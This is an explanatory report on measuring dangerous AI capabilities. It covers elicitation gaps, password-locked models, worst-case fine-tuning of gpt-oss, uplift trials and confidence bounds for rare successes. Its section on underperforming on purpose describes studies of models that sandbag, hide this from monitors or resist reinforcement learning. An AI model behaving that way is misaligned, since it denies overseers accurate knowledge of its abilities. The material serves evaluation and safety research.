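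| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

Real agents can often recover from a failed step, so these figures overstate how easily a run fails. Still, they explain how a model that handles most steps well can almost never finish a run, while a moderately better successor can finish most of them. An evaluator who records only complete takeovers will see zeros until shortly before the model becomes dangerous, but recording how many steps it completes may reveal the change earlier.

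Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on a larger set of tasks, a test called FrontierCyber, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. That is a very large improvement, but it still left 140 challenges unsolved. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of the tasks in the sets that AISI examined, so a more capable model may still fail at a particular attack that an older one could carry out.

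## Can evaluators know how much ability their tests have missed?

AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy may have left an elicitation gap, which is the difference between the performance a test obtained and what a stated amount of further effort would obtain. If a larger token budget would raise a model's success rate from 5% to 30%, the gap is 25 percentage points relative to that budget, and it may be wider relative to a larger one. The gap has no meaningful value for unlimited effort, because enough further training could turn the model into a completely different one.

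A test score is a lower bound on what people can achieve with the model under the tested conditions, because others should get about the same success rate by copying the evaluator's method and may find a better one. An upper bound requires an assumption about who will be trying. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* proposes using a team of testers to stand in for the attackers. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the terrorists who act alone, and each is probably more skilled, so their best result is a reasonable upper bound for that kind of attacker. It isn't an upper bound for a government, or for everyone who might work on the model over the next five years.

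### Why tests fall short

The simplest reason tests miss ability is that the evaluator put in too little effort, which may be true of AISI's tests of GLM-5.2. Evaluators can measure this shortfall by doing the extra work and seeing how much the score rises.

Evaluators can't measure how much more a model could do with methods nobody has invented yet. The first people to test GPT-3 had no way to measure how much step-by-step prompting would help. Redwood Research suggests forecasting such improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance. This works only for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can add safeguards if a later test reveals a dangerous ability but can't recall published weights.

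A model might also underperform on purpose, and then more effort of the same kind may not reveal what it can do. If the model avoids harmful tasks in general, it will probably also do so during ordinary instruction-following training, which will then remove the habit. But that training may never correct a model that holds back only on a few important tests.

### Hiding a known ability

Evaluators can't tell what caused a low score from the score alone, and they usually have no true value to compare it with. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They call a capability hidden from an evaluator if some reasonable prompt would bring it out but the evaluator doesn't know which one. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the ability, so asking a model to translate French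 like a professional counts as reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt doesn't.

The researchers trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score without the password is what an evaluator would see, and the score with it shows that the ability is still there. They then tried to recover the ability without using the password. The share they recovered is

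(score after elicitation − score without password) / (score with password − score without password)

If a model scores 10% without the password, 60% with it and 50% after elicitation, the method has recovered 80% of the hidden ability.

The main experiments used models with about 7 billion weights and four tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining bugs in programs and answering multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, though explanations of bugs stayed well below the score the models reached with the password. Recovering performance on the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one branch of mathematics restored performance in the others, even when each branch had its own password.

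Bad examples worked much less well. When the examples came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their hidden ability, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which relied on examples from an earlier Claude. The same problem will arise whenever a model is better at a task than its testers, since nobody can then write good examples.

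Evaluators who can't write good answers may still be able to recognise them, and can use reinforcement learning to reward the model when it succeeds. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faults. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that was so bad at it that there were few successes to reward.

In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods on password-locked models, including worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals and fine-tuning on correct answers. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) write in *Exploration Hacking* that fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective.

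### Eliciting or teaching?

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models had the ability before fine-tuning, because they had put it there. With an ordinary model, a higher score after training could mean that the training revealed an ability or that it taught one. The difference matters for safety because someone with little money and a few examples may be able to bring out an ability that is already present, while teaching a new one generally takes more data and computation.

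The amount of training needed to bring out an ability is a clue to whether the model already had it. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a small, randomly chosen set of a model's weights and left the rest unchanged. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 16 bits per weight, 100 weights can store about as much as 200 characters of plain text. A complicated skill would hardly fit in that space, so most of what the model needed must already have been in the other weights.

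Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measure of how much useful information a model absorbs in training. Suppose the model gives the correct answer to a training example a probability of p before it trains on that example. The answer then costs −log₂ p bits, which is 0 if the model was certain of it, 1 if p was 50% and 2 if p was 25%. The excess description length, or EDL, is

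EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL

where ℓᵢ is the cost of example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples and L is the finished model's average cost on new examples.

Suppose two models start by guessing among four possible answers, with a loss of 2 bits per example, and both are always certain of the right answer after 1,000 examples. The first becomes certain after two examples, so it has absorbed 4 bits. The second improves steadily, with an average loss of 1 bit per example, so it has absorbed about 1,000 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but training probably elicited an ability the first model already had and taught the second a new one.

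The researchers tested whether EDL tracks what a model already knows by teaching models a skill, such as multiplication, and then training them on a task that used it. Learning the skill first cut the information needed for the second task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, as expected if the skill was now there to elicit. When the researchers shuffled the answers at random, EDL fell to nearly zero, so it doesn't just measure the effort spent on training. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports the same pattern across several model families and types of task, and a single example was sometimes enough to elicit an ability.

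Password-locked models provide another check on the criterion, because we know their abilities were present. Recovering their programming ability took one example, while recovering their ability to answer multiple-choice questions took hundreds. This seems to be a problem for the criterion only if we count examples, and the number of bits is a better guide. The answer to a four-way question carries at most 2 bits, so 300 answers carry at most 600, and one worked program can easily contain that much. Greenblatt and colleagues also suggest that longer answers gave the models more information.

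The criterion is more convincing when a few bits bring a large improvement, because the ability must then have been nearly complete beforehand. If the improvement takes many bits, the ability may have been missing, or the training method may have been a bad way to reach it. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that two training methods can give different values for the same model and data, and that their analysis doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning. A low value also means nothing unless the score rises, because training that fails completely absorbs almost no information either. Some of the early gain may come from learning the expected answer format, so they recommend counting only the answer itself.

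Some cases also fall between eliciting an ability and teaching it. A model that can do nine of the ten steps in a task needs to be taught one step and perhaps given a hint for the rest. A safety assessment may not need to classify such a case. If $1,000 of training can produce a dangerous ability, an attacker can afford it whether the training elicits the ability or teaches it.

### Worst-case fine-tuning

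Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025, it tried to estimate an upper level of the model's ability directly. Testing the released version would be a poor guide to what attackers could do, because they can train away its refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore modified the model as attackers might. They first cut its refusal rate to nearly 0%, with little loss of general ability. They then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in biology, with a web browser, and in hacking, with a command line and a browser.

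They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of over a million dollars. This attacker could train the model much further but couldn't build a comparable one from scratch. The researchers also used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, which few outsiders could match.

The training substantially raised the model's scores on many of the biology tests, partly because the model had stopped refusing. Overall, the fine-tuned model remained below OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its "High" capability threshold. It matched or slightly beat the best open-weight models of the time. The gains in hacking were within the margin of error. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which the model had already been trained extensively to correct. Worked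 examples and two ways of choosing among several attempts added no more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level challenges.

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They are much better evidence than a test of the released version would have been, because they show what a large, stated effort achieved. Still, Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of the maximum. Their training data was fairly small and left out some skills, their scaffolds were simple, and further initial training might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning couldn't. Their comparison with other open-weight models is biased in the opposite direction, because those models didn't get the same treatment. gpt-oss therefore probably added less to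 what attackers already had than the scores suggest.

The estimate also reflects only the methods available when it was made. Somebody who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can still apply a training method from 2027 to it. The failures in hacking were mostly general ones, which suggests that a better general-purpose scaffold could help more than additional hacking exercises.

### Underperforming on purpose

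Models can deliberately underperform, or sandbag, when asked to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which models first took a multiple-choice test normally and were then told to aim for a particular score. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also more susceptible to sandbagging. According to the software company MindStudio, OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to give worse answers than it could and to hide this, and the monitoring systems rarely caught it.

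There is much less evidence that models sandbag unasked. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 had found no instances of sandbagging. How reassuring this is depends on how many cases the monitoring would have caught, and OpenAI's result shows that a monitor can miss most of them. Redwood Research once judged that models were only borderline able to reason about such a strategy, but Jang and colleagues have since found that leading models can reason explicitly about holding back during training if they learn enough about their situation.

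Test scores well below chance can reveal hidden knowledge, and clinical psychologists use them to help identify patients who exaggerate a memory problem. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing. A score of 10 or lower would happen by chance only about once in 7,000 tests, so a person who scores that low probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this method to small language models instructed to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions rather than avoid the right answers. A model that always picks the second option will score about 25% if the right answers are evenly spread across positions, the same as a model that knows nothing.

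*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested detection under more realistic conditions. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which were which. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, it classified one of the five correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

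The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored both locked models to full performance. But it also raised the scores of some harmless models, so a higher score didn't prove a model had been sandbagging. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training against refusals didn't work, and neither did training on tests where the models weren't holding back.

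For someone estimating what an attacker could do, the higher score is the relevant one whether the model was hiding its ability or the first test was just poor. Detecting whether a model hid its ability matters more to a developer deciding whether to trust it with important work, because a model that hides its abilities may be unreliable in other ways too.

Redwood Research points out that a sandbagging model also faces a dilemma. If it holds back on only a few tasks, its results there may look oddly weak next to its results on similar ones, but if it holds back on many, it is working against all the engineers trying to improve it. The dilemma is least severe for abilities with no obvious point of comparison, because nobody knows what score to expect.

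### Artificial and natural hidden abilities

Most of the evidence that fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities comes from models whose abilities researchers hid on purpose, and there are reasons to think these abilities are easier to recover. A password lock can be a simple rule inside the model, whereas an ability that nobody hid on purpose might stay hidden for complicated reasons that vary with the context. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained some of their models to do the task especially well before locking them, which may have made the ability easier to recover.

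One experiment tested whether the main results depend on adding the lock after a model has learned the task. It used very small models that learned to apply simple functions to lists of numbers. Some had the lock from the start of training, while others learned the task first and got the lock afterwards. The first group needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but the total was still small. This makes it less likely that the main results depend on adding the lock late, though these models had only 18 million weights and were far less capable than one that can attack a network.

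The way researchers hide an ability can matter more. Reinforcement learning recovered much of what Greenblatt and colleagues had hidden, but it failed on models that Jang and colleagues built specifically to resist it. Supervised fine-tuning on correct examples then quickly restored the ability in those models. Taylor and colleagues similarly found that sandbagging was harder to detect in models that imitated a real weaker model than in ones that had learned from instructions to do badly. A method that recovers 90% of an ability hidden in one way may therefore recover less when the ability is hidden in another.

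Natural cases of sandbagging would be better evidence, but researchers know of few. In one, some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might be easier to catch than one that researchers made to sandbag, because it might write out its plan in its reasoning. It might be harder to catch if it changed its behaviour in response to the evaluator's methods.

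Artificial locks are most useful for ruling methods out. If a method can't recover an ability that researchers know is there, a low score from that method is poor evidence that an ability is absent. Success on a lock is weaker evidence that a method works, and it applies only to abilities that some prompt would bring out. The score with the password also comes from just one prompt, and a better scaffold might raise it.

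## How much of a model's ability reaches the people who use it?

When an agent attacks a network by itself, as on Zero Energy, its own success rate is the one that matters. In many other threats a person does part of the work, and the model's score can be much higher or lower than what that person achieves with it. A user may leave out a fact the model needs, or pick the wrong answer from several it offers. Even perfect instructions won't help someone who lacks the practical skill to follow them. But a user can also get more out of a model than it would produce alone. Heelan chose which code o3 should read, told it what type of flaw to look for, and could distinguish the real reports from the false ones.

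### Two ways to measure uplift

Uplift is how much better people perform with the model than without it. The comparison group usually keeps ordinary internet access, so that the result shows what the model adds to tools anyone can use. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), safety tests rarely measure uplift.

Let p₀ be the success rate without the model and p₁ the rate with it. Uplift can then be a difference or a ratio:

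difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁ / p₀

Suppose a model raises one group's success rate from 1% to 3% and another's from 30% to 90%. The ratio is 3 in both groups, but the difference is 2 percentage points in the first and 60 in the second. If 1,000 people in each group make one attempt, the model adds about 20 successes in the first group and 600 in the second. Twenty may still be far too many if each success could kill thousands of people. Another weakness of the ratio is that it is undefined if nobody succeeds without the model.

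Both measures also depend on how many attempts people make. If each person makes 50 independent attempts, the model raises the chance of at least one success from 39% to 78% in the first group. People in the second group are almost certain to succeed with or without the model, so the large uplift they got on a single attempt almost disappears.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word doesn't specify the study design, the quantity being estimated or the direction of the effect.

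An evaluator also has to decide how much uplift is worth acting on. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased model. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which ones had the model's help. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the rating scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. A rise from 1% to 3% on a scale from 0 to 100% would not meet this threshold, however many people took part.

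The experts rated 19 to 69% of the model's instruction as expert-level, depending on the domain, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. A model can evidently give expert-level instruction without adding much to what people could find online. Nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

### Where good advice gets lost

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, shows in more detail how a model's ability can fail to reach its users. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name the conditions they suspected and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group who used whatever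 they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they worked alone from the full scenarios, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The uplift was negative, because the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high as those of people using the models (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a success rate of a little under half. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in less than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group's rate.

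A relevant condition came up in 66 to 73% of the conversations, well below the 95% that the models managed alone. One reason is that users left out necessary information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message was incomplete. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

Users then lost about half of what remained:

34% ≈ 69% (a relevant condition comes up) × 50% (the user names it)

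This treats every correct answer as coming from the conversation, so it probably overstates how much the models helped. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of the suggestions were relevant. Of the conditions users listed, 38.7% were relevant, so users chose hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The novice with 100 plausible documents has the same difficulty in choosing.

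Some users steered a model away from its mistakes, and one seems to have held back information to test the model's suggestions. But such cases were too rare to make up for the losses.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but their results on each scenario did not predict how real people did on it. An evaluator who wants to know what people can do with a model apparently has to test people.

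The study dates from late 2024, and the models it used are old. The participants also earned only £2.25 each and had no real symptoms, so a person with a strong motive might have tried harder.

### Novices in the laboratory and at the computer

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet.

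Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), a difference of −1.4 percentage points (roughly −10 to +7, by a standard approximation). The data are therefore compatible with the models more than doubling the success rate, but not with the 15-point gain (from 12% to 27%) that a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted.

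Results on parts of the work were more favourable to the models. In growing cells, 68.8% of the assisted group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). A larger share of the assisted group also reached each intermediate step, except for one of the 22. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes an earlier pilot, had argued that such studies should describe how AI changes what people do rather than test whether uplift exists. The trial had only nine full successes, so the intermediate steps are more informative.

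One explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work takes hands-on skill that text can't convey. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that this is only part of the explanation, and that the models had often given wrong advice. They rechecked the transcripts and notebooks for one task that began with planning on a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 assisted participants had planned correctly and that only 12 of them (21%) had then succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate at the bench to up to 41%.

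Novices gained much more on tasks done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47, who could program, worked on longer tasks and either had models throughout or had only the internet. Access to models more than tripled accuracy, from about 5% to over 17%.

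The paper's headline figure is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is an odds ratio, which compares p/(1 − p) in the two groups, where p is the success rate. An odds ratio of 4.16 raises a 5% success rate to 18%, but it raises a 50% rate to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high. Multiplying a success rate by 4.16 therefore overstates the uplift, and the error grows with the starting rate.

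Assisted novices beat experts without models on three of the four problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results. Models alone often did better than assisted novices. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, a model alone scored 60.5% and assisted novices 42.2%. Humanity's Last Exam was an exception, with 27.8% for assisted novices and 21.1% for the best model alone. However, a few participants had found some of that test's questions online, so the novices' own contribution may have been smaller than it looks. On one virology task the models gave no uplift, probably because the researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper.

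The two biology studies had similar success rates without models, so the tasks, rather than the starting point, probably explain why one found large uplift and the other didn't. A novice can paste a written question into a chat and copy out the answer, and the novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. In the laboratory, participants with a correct answer still had to carry out the work, and the main result required success at all three tasks. In the medical study, the model got a complete question only if the user chose to give it one, and the control group already knew something about common illnesses.

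### Better users and newer models

As one of the trial's authors points out in a METR post (2026), the laboratory trial measured the model's ability and the participants' ability to use it together. The user's skill is therefore part of elicitation, like the prompt or the scaffold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, describes participants who use AI less than researchers expect and others who rely on it too much. Most of the specialists interviewed for it thought that participants in a test of a model's maximum ability should be trained in AI tools or already know them. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training, but 40% of the assisted group still never showed a model a picture of their work.

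Participants who used the models more heavily were no better at growing cells. This is only weak evidence that more practice wouldn't have helped, because people may ask more questions when they are stuck. Zhang and colleagues found that assisted novices improved on most problem sets the longer they worked, while the control group hardly improved, which suggests that people get more help from models when they keep working with them.

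A low average success rate across users can include a few who succeed often, just as a low average across tasks can include some easy ones. A 3% success rate might mean that one person in 20 has a 60% chance and the rest have none. People who attempt an attack are not a random sample of the public, and they may come mostly from the more capable users.

Experts could gain less than novices because they already know much of what the model would tell them, or they could gain more because they ask better questions and notice mistakes. There is little evidence about experts. *Section 2*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers a trial in which trained biologists planned a virology procedure. Plans made with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical failures on average, and none was complete. The average was 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 but 5.6 with the older Opus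 4.5, so either newer models don't always help people more or the trial was too small to tell. A better plan also doesn't guarantee a better result in the lab, and METR expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run than the one with novices.

Developers released four leading models while the laboratory trial was under way, so its results were already dated when they appeared. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written prompts better. These improvements matter most for unskilled users. In the task that Rodriguez and colleagues examined, 60 assisted participants got as far as requesting materials. If all of them had started from a workable plan and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people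 who planned correctly may also have had better manual skills, but it shows how much bad advice could have reduced the uplift. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

### Whose success rate a threat estimate needs

A threat estimate needs the success rate of the people it is about, with and without the model, given the time, skill and equipment they would have. It also needs to be based on the version of the model they could get. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms. The general-use form has extra safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks. Safeguards don't always make much difference, though. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of the assisted participants gave no sign of trouble getting past them.

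If several kinds of people might attempt the same attack, the expected number of extra successes is the sum, over all the groups, of

number of people who try × (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose a model raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3% for 1,000 novices and from 10% to 30% for 50 specialists. Both chances triple, but the model adds about two successes among the novices and ten among the specialists. Applying the novices' rates to everybody would predict about two extra successes instead of 12. If someone instead treated the model's 90% score on a written test as everybody's chance of success, they would expect more than 900. The model could also lead more people to try, which trials with recruited volunteers can't measure.

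## What does a test show when the model rarely or never succeeds?

If an evaluator runs the simulated intrusion ten times and the model fails every time, the measured success rate is 0%. But a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would also fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. The difference between a true rate of zero and a small one matters a great deal to an attacker who can keep trying.

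### The highest rate that the failures allow

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. To get a 95% upper bound on p, we find the value at which this probability is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all n independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is the rate at which n failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. If the true rate were any higher, they would happen less often than that. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

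| Failures in a row (n) | Exact bound on p | 3/n | Chance of success within 100 attempts at the exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | almost 100% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

If the model's success rate is at the exact bound after n failures, the chance of at least one success within k attempts is 1 − 0.05^(k/n). When k equals n, this is 95% however large n is. An evaluator who sees only failures in as many attempts as the attacker will make has therefore ruled out very little. To bring the upper bound on the attacker's chance below 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 failures, with no successes, for every attempt the attacker could make, or about 5,800 for 100 attempts.

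These figures are worst cases. To get a best guess, a Bayesian evaluator might start by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next k attempts is then k/(n + 1 + k). For the next 100 attempts, that chance is 90% after ten failures and 25% after 300. An evaluator who initially thought the task was far beyond the model would get lower figures, and with only ten runs the starting assumption matters a lot.

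The most common error bar is useless when a model never succeeds. For n pass-or-fail results, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share of successes, and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of s. When s is zero, so is the standard error, and the interval after ten failures is exactly zero, as if the model could never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that these intervals are unreliable for small tests even when the model gets some answers right. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the older Wilson interval. After ten failures, both have an upper end of about 28%.

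### Same task, same method, separate runs

The bound applies only to the tested task and elicitation, and only if the runs are independent. If all the runs relied on the same outdated description of the network, that one error could have caused all 300 failures.

Even a change of wording can make the bound irrelevant. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had one model reword harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. Phi-4, a small model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request in its original wording, and a 19% chance with the most effective rewording. This experiment measured the model's tendency to refuse, but ability can also depend on the prompt.

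Lowering the temperature can turn a small success rate into an exact zero. Suppose the right token has a 30% chance and a wrong one has 70%. At temperature zero, the software picks the wrong one every time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore advises evaluators not to lower the temperature just to get steadier scores. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 requests when the software always picked the most likely token. But with 10,000 random samples per request, it gave a harmful answer at least once to 74% of them.

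Failures at one task are also weak evidence about other tasks. Suppose a model makes 30 attempts at each of ten different intrusions and always fails. Treating these as 300 equivalent failures gives an upper bound of about 1% on its success rate, but that bound is valid only if every intrusion has the same success rate. If the model can reliably carry out some kinds of intrusion and never others, repeating each one adds almost no information, and the evaluator effectively has ten observations. The model might then be able to carry out up to 26% of similar intrusions. Even this figure assumes that the ten are a random sample of the intrusions that matter.

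When a test has some successes, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for results that tend to go together. A cluster could be all the runs at one task, or all the questions about one passage of text. The formula is

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

where SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are two different results from the same cluster, s̄ is the average of all n results, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If results within a cluster tend to be alike, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. For example, if the model always succeeds at one of the ten intrusions and never at the others, its average score is 10%. The ordinary standard error is 1.7 percentage points, but the clustered one is 9.5.

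The difference can be large in real tests too. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 without clustering. The test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

But if every result is zero, the clustered standard error is also zero, because every term in its formula is zero, so it doesn't show how uncertain the result is. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors were too small when there was little data, and that a Bayesian model of the differences between clusters did better. A simple precaution after a test with no successes is to calculate the upper bound on the success rate from the number of tasks instead of the number of runs.

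### Multiplying the steps

An evaluator can estimate a rare success by dividing the task into milestones that the agent must reach in order. The agent starts from each milestone in turn and tries to reach the next. Multiplying the results gives the chance of completing the whole task:

P(task) = P(first) × P(second, given first) × P(third, given second)

Suppose an agent gets into a network in 10% of runs. Starting from inside, it gains administrator rights in 20% of runs, and starting with those rights, it reaches the target server in 5%. The chance of doing all three is 10% × 20% × 5%, or 0.1%. If an evaluator ran the full attack 300 times, there would be a 74% chance that every run failed. If the evaluator instead split the 300 runs equally among the three starting points, they would expect 10, 20 and 5 successes. Multiplying the three measured success rates would estimate the overall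 chance with a typical error of about 57% of its value. Getting the same precision from full attacks would take about 3,100 runs.

Phuong and colleagues proposed this method for dangerous-capability tests in 2024. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested it on ten tasks with two to eight milestones each, such as fixing a program and using its output in a calculation. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o 100 times on each complete task and 100 times from each milestone. The method worked well when a complete run counted as a success only if the agent reached every milestone in order, with just one of the ten true success rates falling outside its interval. When any correct final answer counted, seven fell outside, and the method's estimates were consistently too low.

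The estimates were too low because agents found other routes to the answer. On one task, GPT-4o succeeded in 79% of complete runs, but the milestone estimate was 39%. An attacker's agent could also take another route, so estimates that are too low for this reason understate the risk. The method is meant for tasks that the model rarely solves, and only one of the ten tasks was of that kind. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved it in 3% of runs, while the milestone estimate was 0.1%, with an upper limit of 0.3%. Three successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 0.6%, which is still twice the upper limit.

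Multiplying the steps' success rates can also give a wrong estimate if the same hidden factor affects every step. Suppose that in 10% of runs the agent picks a strategy that works for every step, and in the rest it fails at all of them. If the evaluator tests three milestones separately, each has a 10% success rate and the product is 0.1%, but the agent would complete the whole task in 10% of runs.

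### When every milestone ends in failure

If the agent never gets past one milestone, the product is zero and the evaluator needs an upper bound again. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines a case from Phuong and colleagues' tests in which two Gemini models each failed all ten runs at every milestone of a four-milestone task. Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task in one attempt.

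For an attacker with many attempts, the risk depends on how much progress each failure erases. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count each try at a milestone as one attempt, and ask how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, the answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

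The difference arises because forty failures are compatible with a success rate of about 8.8% at every milestone. An agent that has to start again after each failure needs four successes in a row, and at that rate its chance of getting them is about 1 in 16,600 on each pass. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total. With 100 attempts, the first agent's chance of finishing is below 0.6%, but the second's could be as high as 98%. An intruder who keeps a foothold after a failed step is more like the second agent.

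Both calculations assume that there are no other routes, that no hidden factor links the attempts, that the agent doesn't improve as it goes, and that it does no better from positions it reaches by itself than from those the evaluator prepared. The record of failures doesn't test any of these assumptions.

### Help from an expert

Some tasks have no natural milestones. For these, Phuong and colleagues proposed a method called expert best-of-N. At each step the model produces N possible actions, the evaluator ranks them from the most to the least probable, and an expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks the one in position i, the method gives that step a probability of

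1 / (i(i + 1))

and multiplies the steps together. If the expert picks the first, second and first actions in a three-step task, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/2, or about 4%.

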